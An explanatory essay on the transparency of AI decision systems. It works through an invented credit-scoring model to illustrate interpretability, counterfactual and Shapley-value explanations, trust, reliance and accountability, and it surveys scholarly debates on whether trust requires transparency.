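# Transparency of AI decisions, trust, and the human choices behind models

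## What it means to know why a model decided

Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help them decide who gets credit, treatment, bail or a job interview. The core of such a system is a model, a calculation that turns information about a case into an output, which may be a score, a category or, for a language model, a passage of text. Each piece of information the model uses is a factor (computer scientists say "feature"). An applicant's income is a factor in a credit model, and a phrase in a user's prompt can be a factor in a language model. Transparency means that true information is available about how a model decides or about how people made it. A lender might provide only the first kind of information, by publishing its formula without saying where the formula came from.

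Much of the research on transparency starts from the claim that people can trust an AI system only if someone can say which factors its decisions rest on. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, observed that researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops ways for people to understand model outputs, often give trust as their motive but seldom define it or say how an explanation would produce it. An explanation here is a statement to a particular person of why a model produced an output. It should contain different things depending on which "why" the person is asking. An invented lender with a very small model illustrates the difference.

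### How a model learns from examples

Suppose the lender has records of several thousand past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, number of missed payments on earlier debts, years at the same address, and whether the borrower repaid the loan. The lender wants a model to predict repayment from the other three items. The records are the training data, and repayment is the target (or label), the quantity the model learns to predict. A target often stands in for something the model's makers care about more, such as profit.

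Nobody writes the rule by hand. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, separate the learner, a program that people write, from the model that the learner produces. In a simple case the learner begins with arbitrary weights for the three factors, computes a score for every past borrower, measures how badly the scores match the record of who repaid, and shifts the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the error. It repeats the step until further shifts stop helping. For the invented lender the result is:

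Score = 20 + 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

The lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. A person set that threshold, the cutoff, and the learner had no part in it.

People shape the weights too, though less directly. Enni and Assent point out that examples alone under-specify a task, because many models fit the same records and developers have to add assumptions to choose one. Here somebody assumed that a weighted sum would be adequate, so a borrower's sixth missed payment counts exactly as much as the first. Training could not have produced a different result, because a weighted sum of these factors gives every missed payment the same weight.

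### Calculations that a person can and cannot follow

An applicant with an income of 40 thousand, two missed payments and three years at her address gets 20 + 20 − 16 + 6 = 30 points, and the lender refuses her. Anyone can check this calculation by hand. An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict version of this test, under which a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton cites a 2011 technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum.

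Lipton doubts, however, that any family of models is automatically transparent. A person can't follow a weighted sum of thousands of factors, and it may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Weights can also mislead even when they are readable. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes factors for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

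Suppose the lender gives the same records, with a few hundred more factors, to a large neural network, a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units. An engineer can still print out every number in it. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, note that the internal state of a modern model can run to millions of interdependent variables, and that it is extremely hard to convey this state to a layperson in a form she could reason with. This problem, which differs from secrecy, is what Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call inscrutability. People can inspect the model and still not understand it. If the lender published the whole network, the refused applicant still would not understand why she was refused.

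For models of this kind, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The method might change one input at a time and record how the score changes, or fit a small, readable model to the large one's behaviour near a single case. Lipton remarks that humans may be interpretable only in this way, since the process by which people decide and the process by which they explain may be distinct. The comparison leads him to warn that a developer who tunes explanations until they satisfy their audience may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

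### Three questions about one refusal

When the refused applicant asks why, she may want to know which factors influenced this decision, how the model works overall, or why its makers chose this target, these factors and this cutoff. Even for a model with three factors, a good answer to one of these questions leaves the others largely unanswered.

Take the factors behind her own refusal. One way to identify them is to compare her with the average applicant, who scores 51, and to split the gap of 21 points:

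| Factor | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −12 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5 | −4 |
| Score | 30 | 51 | −21 |

Each number above the total in the last column is an attribution, which is one factor's share of a single output. For a weighted sum, attributions can be calculated with just subtraction and multiplication. When factors interact, researchers use more elaborate methods such as Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over many combinations of factors. According to these attributions, missed payments account for most of the unfavorable effect on the output.

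The account depends on whom the applicant is compared with, though. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes official guidance from 1985 on American credit rules, which suggests two ways for a creditor to find the main reasons for a refusal. The creditor may measure the applicant's shortfall against all applicants, as in the table, or against those who only just passed. Suppose the invented lender's barely successful applicants average an income of 56 thousand, two missed payments and four years at their address, which comes to exactly 40 points. Compared with them, the refused applicant falls 8 points short on income, 2 on address and none on missed payments, so the main reason for the refusal is now her income. Both this reason and the earlier one are true, although the model and the applicant are the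 same.

She could instead ask what would have had to be different. With no missed payments, she would have scored 46 and the lender would have approved her. This is a counterfactual explanation. As Wachter and colleagues define it, it names the factors that would need to be different, holds everything else constant, and ideally changes as little as possible. They say it can help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change next time. If the lender's record of two missed payments is wrong, the applicant knows what to dispute.

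But there are several counterfactuals, and "as little as possible" does not determine which one to give. An income of 60 thousand would also have brought her to 40 points, and so would eight years at her address. There is no common unit for comparing 20 thousand more in income with five more years at the same address. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that a counterfactual names a change that is sufficient but not necessary, and that an applicant would want the change she finds least burdensome, but the lender does not know how burdensome she would find each one.

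Factors also do not correspond neatly to things a person can do. She cannot undo the two missed payments. Barocas and colleagues add that one action often changes several factors at once, and the same is true with the invented lender. If she moves to another city for a job that pays 60 thousand, her years at address drop to zero and she scores 34, so the lender refuses her again even though she followed the income counterfactual. If she stays where she is for three more years and her pay rises to 48 thousand, she scores 40 and passes. Barocas and colleagues conclude that the two styles of explanation serve different purposes. A comparison with other applicants justifies the decision by showing what the lender held against her, while a counterfactual is closer to advice.

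This lender's formula also shows how the model works overall. A missed payment weighs as much as 16 thousand of income or four years at an address. Income has no ceiling, so an applicant who earns 500 thousand, has missed twenty payments and has just moved scores 110 and gets the loan. The refused applicant could not have learned that from her own case, however well the lender explained it. If the model were opaque, she would have only explanations of single cases, and quite possibly so would the lender. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) acknowledges that its method, which produces a usable refusal notice by changing inputs and observing outputs, leaves the classifier a black box.

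Yet even the full formula doesn't show why the lender chose it. Suppose the lender had set its cutoff at 30. The applicant would have her loan with the same score, and the split of −5, −12 and −4 would be identical. An explanation that attributes the whole gap to her income, her payments and her address therefore leaves out the lender's choice of cutoff, which could have reversed the result on its own. The cutoff is a design choice, meaning a decision that affects a system's outputs and that the people building it could have made differently. Other design choices also contributed to the refusal. If the lender had trained the model to predict profit instead of repayment, borrowers who pay late and incur fees might have scored fairly well. If it had counted only the past year's missed payments, hers might not have counted. Somebody also decided to include years at address, which works against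 anyone who moves often, and to train the model on past borrowers, all of whom the lender had once approved.

Selbst and Barocas argue that describing a model's rules and explaining why it has those rules require different remedies. They argue that the explanation has to come from the development process, including the options developers considered and dropped. Enni and Assent hold that people design a model as well as letting it learn. They propose that developers write down their answers to eight questions as they work: what the model is for, which examples show the desired behaviour, how to represent them, what type of model to use, how to compare candidate models, how to search among them, how to present the output, and how to evaluate performance in use.

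Lipton retells a medical case that shows why this history matters. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. A doctor could easily read that rule, and it accurately described the records. The rule arose because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have received less of the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

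### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and accountability

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when it could fail them. Jacovi and colleagues insist that there is no trust without risk. The loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks being denied a loan she deserves. Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for a stated purpose. Calling a model trustworthy means little without naming that purpose, because a model may be fit to rank applicants by likelihood of repayment but unfit to set their interest rates.

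Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who believes a model's predictions because its interface looks expensive. They propose measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If trust does not change, something other than the model's quality was causing it. By this standard, an explanation that makes applicants more comfortable with a bad model does harm.

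Reliance describes how people act rather than how they feel. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and that reliance is appropriate only when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. If the lender's model is right about nine applicants in ten, a loan officer who always follows it will also be right nine times in ten, but she will repeat every one of its mistakes. Experimenters do not always distinguish these concepts. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have used the number of times people follow a model's predictions to measure both well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

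Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or institution to justify a decision and to answer for it if it was wrong. Most recent work builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) summarises that account as an actor's enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, such as a court, an oversight committee or even a journalist. The forum can question the actor, judge it and possibly see it punished. The paper treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The invented lender could print its formula on every refusal letter, but it would still not be accountable to the applicant if no one there had to defend the cutoff or lost anything when it was indefensible. The paper also revives two older worries of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of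 its co-authors. The first is that so many people contribute to a system that none of them is blamed, and the second is that staff blame the computer as if it were a moral actor.

### What each party needs to know

The applicant needs to know which facts about her the lender used, whether they are right, what she could realistically change, and whom to ask for a review. She can learn most of that without seeing the formula. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists another question that people in her position ask: "Am I being treated fairly?" She can't answer that from her own case alone, because fairness depends on how the lender treats other applicants.

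The loan officer, by contrast, sees many applicants and has to decide when to overrule the score, so she needs to know where the model tends to go wrong. If it does well for salaried people and badly for the self-employed, whose income varies from year to year, knowing that may help her more than a list of factors for each case. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness amounts to the user having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

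Developers ask whether the system works as they intended and whether it complies with the law. They need to know how the whole model behaves, including on applicants unlike those in the training data, and enough about how the records were produced to catch another misleading rule like the asthma one before anyone acts on it. They also need a written record of their reasoning, because a developer who inherits the model three years later will otherwise find a cutoff of 40 with no explanation.

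A regulator is a forum in Bovens's sense, and it needs an account from the lender. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) gives examples of what such an account covers: the models and data used, the intended use, the planned outcomes and the possible malfunctions. *Accountability Capture* (2025) adds records of the organisation's internal processes, alongside its technical logs. If the regulator suspects that using years at address as a factor shuts out tenants, who tend to move more often than owners, it will want approval rates for both groups, a comparison with a version of the model without that factor, and the name of whoever decided to keep it. Refusal letters would not provide this information, even if the regulator had many of them and all were accurate.

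## Arguments over whether trust requires transparency

The claim that people can trust an AI system only if someone can say which factors its decisions rest on can mean several things. It can mean that people will not trust an opaque system, that they would have no good reason to trust it, or that they could not hold anyone accountable for its decisions. Some writers go further and treat transparency as sufficient, so that trust or accountability follows once people know how a system decides. An argument for one of these claims often gives little support to the others.

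### Whether people trust what they can see into

As a claim about psychology, the idea that trust requires transparency is plainly false. Passengers board aircraft whose control software they could not understand, and Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks expensive.

Transparency does not reliably produce trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that openness reduces secrecy, but that deception damages trust more. An institution can publish a great deal and still mislead people, and those who cannot sort or check the material are left confused. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised similar doubts about making algorithms transparent in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). An organisation can hide important facts in a mass of disclosures, and people who see inside a system may not understand it or have the power to change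 it.

Disclosure can also lower trust for good reason. A tenant may trust the invented lender less after learning that it marks down anyone who has recently moved. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations do not consistently raise trust in experiments and often reduce it. The serious dispute is therefore whether people need transparency to have good grounds for trust, and whether they need it to hold anyone to account.

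### What makes trust warranted

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They also hold that people trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. They describe two ways warranted trust can arise. A user may follow the model's reasoning and find that it agrees with what she knows about sound reasoning in the field, or she may rely on evidence about the model's behaviour, such as test results, its record in use, or the judgement of an expert who has examined it. Knowing the factors behind a decision helps with the first way, but a user who knows none of them can still have warranted trust through the second, provided the evaluation is itself trustworthy.

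Baltes and colleagues write that philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which matches what the trusted party can do. A loan officer who reads convincing test reports about a model has justified trust in it. If somebody forged the reports, her trust is not well grounded. Jacovi and colleagues would also call it unwarranted, because the model's quality did not cause it.

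Some philosophers hold that monitoring someone means not trusting them. Baltes and colleagues cite an argument by Ferrario and Loi that explanations of AI are a form of monitoring and so cannot contribute to trust directly. On that view, an explanation makes trust less necessary. If trust is instead a willingness to depend on something that could fail, a loan officer can check some of a model's reasoning and trust the rest.

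### An error that good test results would hide

The best-known argument for looking inside a model comes from the pneumonia system mentioned earlier. In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but in a more readable model trained on the same records, the researchers found the rule that rated asthma patients as lower risk. In a 2015 account of the case, Rich Caruana and colleagues traced the rule to the hospitals' practice of sending these patients straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably picked up the same pattern and might have picked up others that nobody would notice.

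Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are records kept back from training. Some invented figures show why this test would have missed the problem. Suppose that 10 per cent of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and that 5 per cent of those with asthma die if they receive intensive care but 20 per cent die without it. Every asthma patient in the training records received intensive care, so their death rate there is 5 per cent. The held-out records come from the same hospitals and have the same rate, so a model that predicts 5 per cent passes the test. A model that predicted 20 per cent would look badly wrong, although that is the figure a doctor needs when deciding whom to send home. Testing on more records of the same kind would only add support for the wrong model. The error would show up once a hospital acted on the predictions and the death rate among asthma patients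 rose from 5 to 20 per cent.

So accuracy on similar data does not justify trusting a model whose use changes how people are treated. It is less clear whether knowing the model's factors would justify that trust. The researchers caught this error because a readable model displayed the rule and because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. If the misleading factor had been an obscure laboratory value, they could have read its weight without suspecting anything. In both cases, they needed to know how the hospitals had treated the patients in the records, which is a fact about how the model was made.

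Cynthia Rudin draws a stronger conclusion in the paper on high-stakes decisions discussed earlier. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in nine cases out of ten is wrong in the tenth, and the person affected cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. Rudin also denies that an interpretable model usually requires giving up accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful factors such as age and number of previous arrests. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She proposes that nobody deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

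One reply, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, accepts that the explanations Rudin rejects only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that approximations can still improve users' working understanding, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Whether particular methods achieve even an approximation is a technical question. Rudin's proposal doesn't depend on the answer, because when two models perform equally well, people lose little by choosing the one they can check. Her proposal leaves open the harder case, in which the black box is clearly better.

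### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London discusses that case in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. They had good grounds for prescribing both drugs because there was evidence that they worked.

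London also thinks that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually refuted that belief. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene had more cancer and more deaths than the control group. He argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a theory of why something should work. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because it leads to deaths if a black box detects disease more accurately than the alternatives.

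London also reads the pneumonia case differently. He argues that the prediction of lower risk for asthma patients was correct, given the care they normally received, but that it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care. He proposes approving models for specific uses, as regulators approve drugs for specific conditions, and testing them against current practice in prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the time of the decision. He warns that a readable model may even encourage misuse, because people who can read an association are tempted to treat it as a cause.

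Comparing a model to a medicine such as aspirin sets a demanding standard of evidence. A randomised trial gives a drug to some patients and not to others, so it shows what happens when doctors intervene. A test on held-out records shows only whether the model's predictions match what happened before it was in use. A hospital with only the second kind of evidence cannot cite aspirin to justify trusting a model it cannot explain.

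Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out two further differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Aspirin's mechanism is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works, so a developer can be asked to justify her choice of a particular target.

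Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this preference into account. A model benefits patients only if clinicians use it. If a black box is right in 95 per cent of cases but clinicians ignore it half the time, its accuracy overstates what patients gain. This is a good reason to measure how clinicians and the model perform together, though the result could favour either kind of model.

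### Reliability in place of transparency

London's argument leaves it unclear how much evidence of reliability is enough. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a general account called computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can describe the process. On this view, doctors would be justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if a reliable program calculated it.

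They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulation. Developers can compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data. They can vary its assumptions to check whether a result is an accident of how they built it. They can examine the successes and failures of earlier implementations, and experts can judge the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust. Suppose one program makes a diagnosis and a second produces a chart meant to show how the first reached it. The doctor needs a reason to believe the chart, and if the second program is opaque too, she is no better off. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations. It has little force against an interpretable model, where the calculation a person follows is the one that produces the output, and to that extent it supports Rudin.

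Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is not entirely consistent. They present reliabilism as doing without it, yet they also write that transparency "by itself is necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues asked them to clarify this tension. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma called reliabilism a genuine alternative to transparency that does not require looking inside the algorithm. They added that the list of indicators is not fixed, and that different indicators provide different degrees of trust. That makes the account more flexible, but a hospital still has to decide which indicators it needs and how strong each must be.

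Durán and Jongsma themselves stress that reliable results do not determine what a doctor should do. If a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. Both doctors accept the prediction and put safety first. Véliz and colleagues doubt that people can always separate the prediction from the decision about treatment. A program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may already include a judgement about how much pain is worth how much extra life, and patients cannot disagree with that judgement if they cannot see it.

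In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction matters because a doctor who reviews each recommendation can add what the program left out, but only if she is prepared to overrule it.

### Explanations that fail between ideal parties

Some explanations may be out of reach even when everybody wants them. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search. The explainer knows a number of concepts, N_R, and the listener shares some of them, N_K. To explain an unfamiliar concept, the explainer must find a shared one and build from there, but she does not know in advance which concepts are shared, so she tries them one at a time. Both parties are honest and rational, they want the same outcome, and they communicate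 perfectly. If every concept connects directly to every other, the expected number of attempts is

N_R / (N_K + 1)

An explainer with 1,000 concepts, 9 of them shared, needs 100 attempts on average to find a shared one, or 10 if 99 are shared. Expertise can make explanation harder, because learning more concepts lengthens the search if the shared part stays the same.

Each attempt also takes time, and each failure is a sign that the two share less than they hoped. Suppose they start by treating every possible amount of overlap as equally likely. They should then give the first attempt a one-in-two chance of success, the second about one in three, the third about one in four, and so on. If they value a successful explanation at 100 and the time each attempt takes at 15, it is rational to stop after five failures, because the expected value of a sixth attempt is only about 14. A pair who share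 9 concepts out of 1,000 have some common ground, but they will give up at that point about 96 times in 100. Truong and colleagues find that people who are confident about how much they share persist for longer.

Unlike most teachers, the explainer in the model never asks the listener what she already knows, although a single good question could replace hundreds of blind attempts. The model is also about conveying an unfamiliar idea, but an applicant doesn't need to grasp one to learn that a lender recorded two missed payments against her.

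Even if the result holds, trust is inevitable only for someone who is going to use the output, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the user can reject it instead. They also worry that language models can produce compelling but spurious explanations, which would win undeserved trust. Their model explains why people may have to do without explanations, but it doesn't show that a particular system deserves their trust. To establish that, they recommend verifiable track records in specific domains, as with calculators, which people trust because they have been consistently right.

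### How far a track record reaches

A calculator is close to the ideal case for trust without transparency, because anyone can check a sum immediately, arithmetic doesn't change, and a wrong answer is wrong for everyone. A model may also deserve trust, even if nobody can say which factors it uses, when it has a long record in similar conditions and people soon learn whether its answers were right.

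A track record has to be long if errors are serious. By a statistical rule of thumb, someone who has seen no errors in n independent cases can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A system that reads scans in a busy hospital may reach that number in weeks. If a system predicts whether borrowers will repay over five years, the results take five years, and by then the lender may have replaced the model.

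The hypothetical lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its record could look excellent even if it turned away thousands of good borrowers. The pneumonia records had a similar gap, because they included no asthma patients who had gone without the extra care. Collecting more of the same data won't fill such a gap, but a lender can fill it by, for example, approving a small random sample of applicants below the cutoff.

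Records also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When a scan is ambiguous, the program rightly treats patients from a postcode with a toxic factory as more likely to have a severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program still treats these patients the same way. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and once the tumours are gone, nobody can observe that they were harmless. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

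Transparency would help the hospital decide when an old test has stopped being good evidence, though it wouldn't replace testing. If the hospital knew that postcode was a factor, and why it had once been informative, it would know to test the program again when the factory closed. Otherwise it would have to repeat its tests on a schedule and hope to choose the right patients.

### When a person has to contest a decision

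Even an accurate, current record of how often a system's decisions are correct is of little use to someone who thinks her own case is an exception. If a lender wrongly refuses 5 of every 100 applicants it turns down, it can truthfully tell all 100 that 95 per cent of its refusals are correct, but the five cannot use that figure to show that their own refusals were wrong.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for transparency on the grounds that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy. This means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. The interest is important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and much of the credit system. On her account, an interest gives rise to a right if it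 is important and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burdens of the right are tolerable.

One of her examples is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal employment regulator. Vredenburgh suggests that applicants whose fathers were not lawyers might have had the same evidence and not known what it meant. To contest a decision, people usually need to know why the institution thinks a factor is relevant, so she argues that they are owed a "normative explanation", which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know what generally causes the outcomes that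 the rules reward.

Unlike a right to a list of factors, the right Vredenburgh proposes would therefore give the refused loan applicant the lender's reason for counting years at address, which no attribution contains. It would not require a reconstruction of how the model processed the applicant's case. Vredenburgh cites an Australian government program that estimated benefit claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the general method, recipients could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own notices.

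A simple explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one may be unintelligible to the person who needs it, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should describe their rules at a high level and that people should have free access to experts who can interpret them, much as caseworkers help welfare claimants. Where no accurate high-level description exists, her answer depends on what is at stake. She rules out opaque procedures for serious harms and entitlements if people have no opportunity to learn how to comply with the rules. For benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, she allows vaguer explanations as long as the competitors are equally well placed to understand them.

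In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends evaluating the systems' outcomes instead. This can show that a lender refuses tenants more often than homeowners, but it is less helpful to a single tenant whose file contains an error, unless someone also has a duty to check the file.

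John Zerilli and colleagues raise a different objection, that people demand more transparency from machines than from one another. Durán and Jongsma summarise them as rejecting the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. A judge or loan officer can state reasons, but nobody, including her, can trace the process in her brain, and her reasons may be rationalisations. This objection is effective against a demand to see every step of a model's calculation, but much less so against Vredenburgh, who asks for a rule and reasons for it, from human bureaucracies as well as machines. Her paper begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge.

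Differences between people and models may also justify asking more of those who use models. An appeal panel can question a loan officer, compare her answers with her other decisions, and discipline her if she lied. A mistake in a model can affect everyone who applies, not just the applicants one officer handles. These differences are reasons to demand more from the lender, which can be questioned and penalised, even if the model is no more opaque than the officer.

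The philosopher Seth Lazar derives a similar requirement from the nature of political power. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, he argues that governing power must be able to be widely known and, if need be, challenged, and that opaque computer systems may make that impossible. Because his argument concerns legitimacy, showing that a model is reliable, or even that it never makes mistakes, does not answer it.

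Accountability therefore requires some transparency, though not about every factor and weight. But transparency alone is not enough. Vredenburgh observes that a person who learns why the state denied her benefits cannot overturn the decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process does not help people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

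## Tests of methods that name the factors behind a prediction

A lender with a simple scoring formula can work out by subtraction which factors counted against a refused applicant. A lender with an opaque model has to use a post-hoc method, and the most common ones produce attributions. Attributions help the applicant only if they are faithful, meaning that they name the factors that actually produced the output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people can seldom check this directly, because nobody knows the true importance of each factor in a complex model. Researchers have therefore tested faithfulness indirectly, by scrambling models to see whether the explanations change, comparing the output of different methods, and checking whether attributions predict what happens when an input changes.

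### Dividing a score between factors

The best-known method adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the rule to predictions with a software package called SHAP. It treats the factors as partners and divides among them the gap between an applicant's score and the average score.

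Suppose an opaque credit model uses only income and missed payments. The score is 50 when neither factor is known, 45 when only the applicant's income is known, 40 when only her missed payments are known, and 29 when both are. To divide the gap of 21 points, the method reveals the factors one at a time, records how much the score moves at each step, and averages over the possible orders:

| Order in which the factors become known | Income | Missed payments |
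|---|---|---|
| Income first | 45 − 50 = −5 | 29 − 45 = −16 |
| Missed payments first | 29 − 40 = −11 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average (the attribution) | −8 | −13 |

The order matters because the factors interact. Separately they lower the score by 5 and 10 points, but together they lower it by 21. The extra 6 points come from the combination, and the method gives each factor half of them.

With M factors there are M! possible orders (M × (M − 1) × … × 1), and the attribution of factor i is

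φ_i = (1/M!) × Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

R runs over all the orders, S_R is the set of factors that come before factor i in order R, and v(S) is the score when only the factors in S are known. For income in the example, this gives ½ × [(45 − 50) + (29 − 40)] = −8.

Shapley's rule is provably the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that interchangeable partners get equal shares. Each additional factor doubles the number of combinations, so the calculation quickly becomes larger. Krishna and colleagues could calculate exact values for a model with 7 factors, which has 128 combinations. A model with 20 factors has more than a million, so they used a sample of 3,000.

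### What it means for a factor to be unknown

The proof takes the scores v(S) as given, but a model cannot run with an input missing. The score when only income is known therefore has to be an average over possible numbers of missed payments, and somebody has to decide which applicants those numbers come from. They could be all applicants, or only those with the same income. If people on low incomes miss more payments, the two averages differ.

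Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the consequences with a small model. It has two input factors, but its output is always the value of factor 1. In the data, the two factors are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the case to explain, both are 1, so the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, so the method has to divide a difference of 0.5 between the two factors.

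| What is known | Average output if the factors vary independently | Average output if they keep their correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Factor 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of factor 1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution of factor 2** | **0** | **0.25** |

The averages differ only when factor 2 alone is known. If the factors vary independently, learning factor 2 leaves the average at 0.5, because factor 1 could still have either value. If they keep their correlation, learning that factor 2 is 1 reveals that factor 1 is also 1, so factor 2 gets half the credit even though the model never reads it.

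*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains what each version measures. The "interventional" version, which varies the factors independently, shows how the prediction would change if somebody forced one input to a different value. The "conditional" version, which respects the correlation, shows how the expected prediction changes once somebody observes the factor.

Janzing and colleagues think the first version is right for explaining a model. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers typed into the program. Income and missed payments may be connected in her life, but only the typed numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one number without changing the other. The drawback is that the altered cases may be impossible, as in the small example, where the method has to run the model with one factor at 1 and the other at 0, a combination that never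 occurs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how this makes a model extrapolate to cases where it had little or no training data, so part of the attribution may reflect how the model behaves on people who do not exist.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional attribution should depend on the purpose, and they tested this on two problems. They first trained a model to predict default on loans from the American company LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the factors by attribution and, following that order, set up to ten of them to their average values one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one gave credit to factors that had little effect on the model's predictions.

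The second problem used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The model had used only a few genes from each correlated group, but a biologist looking for causes would also want to test the others.

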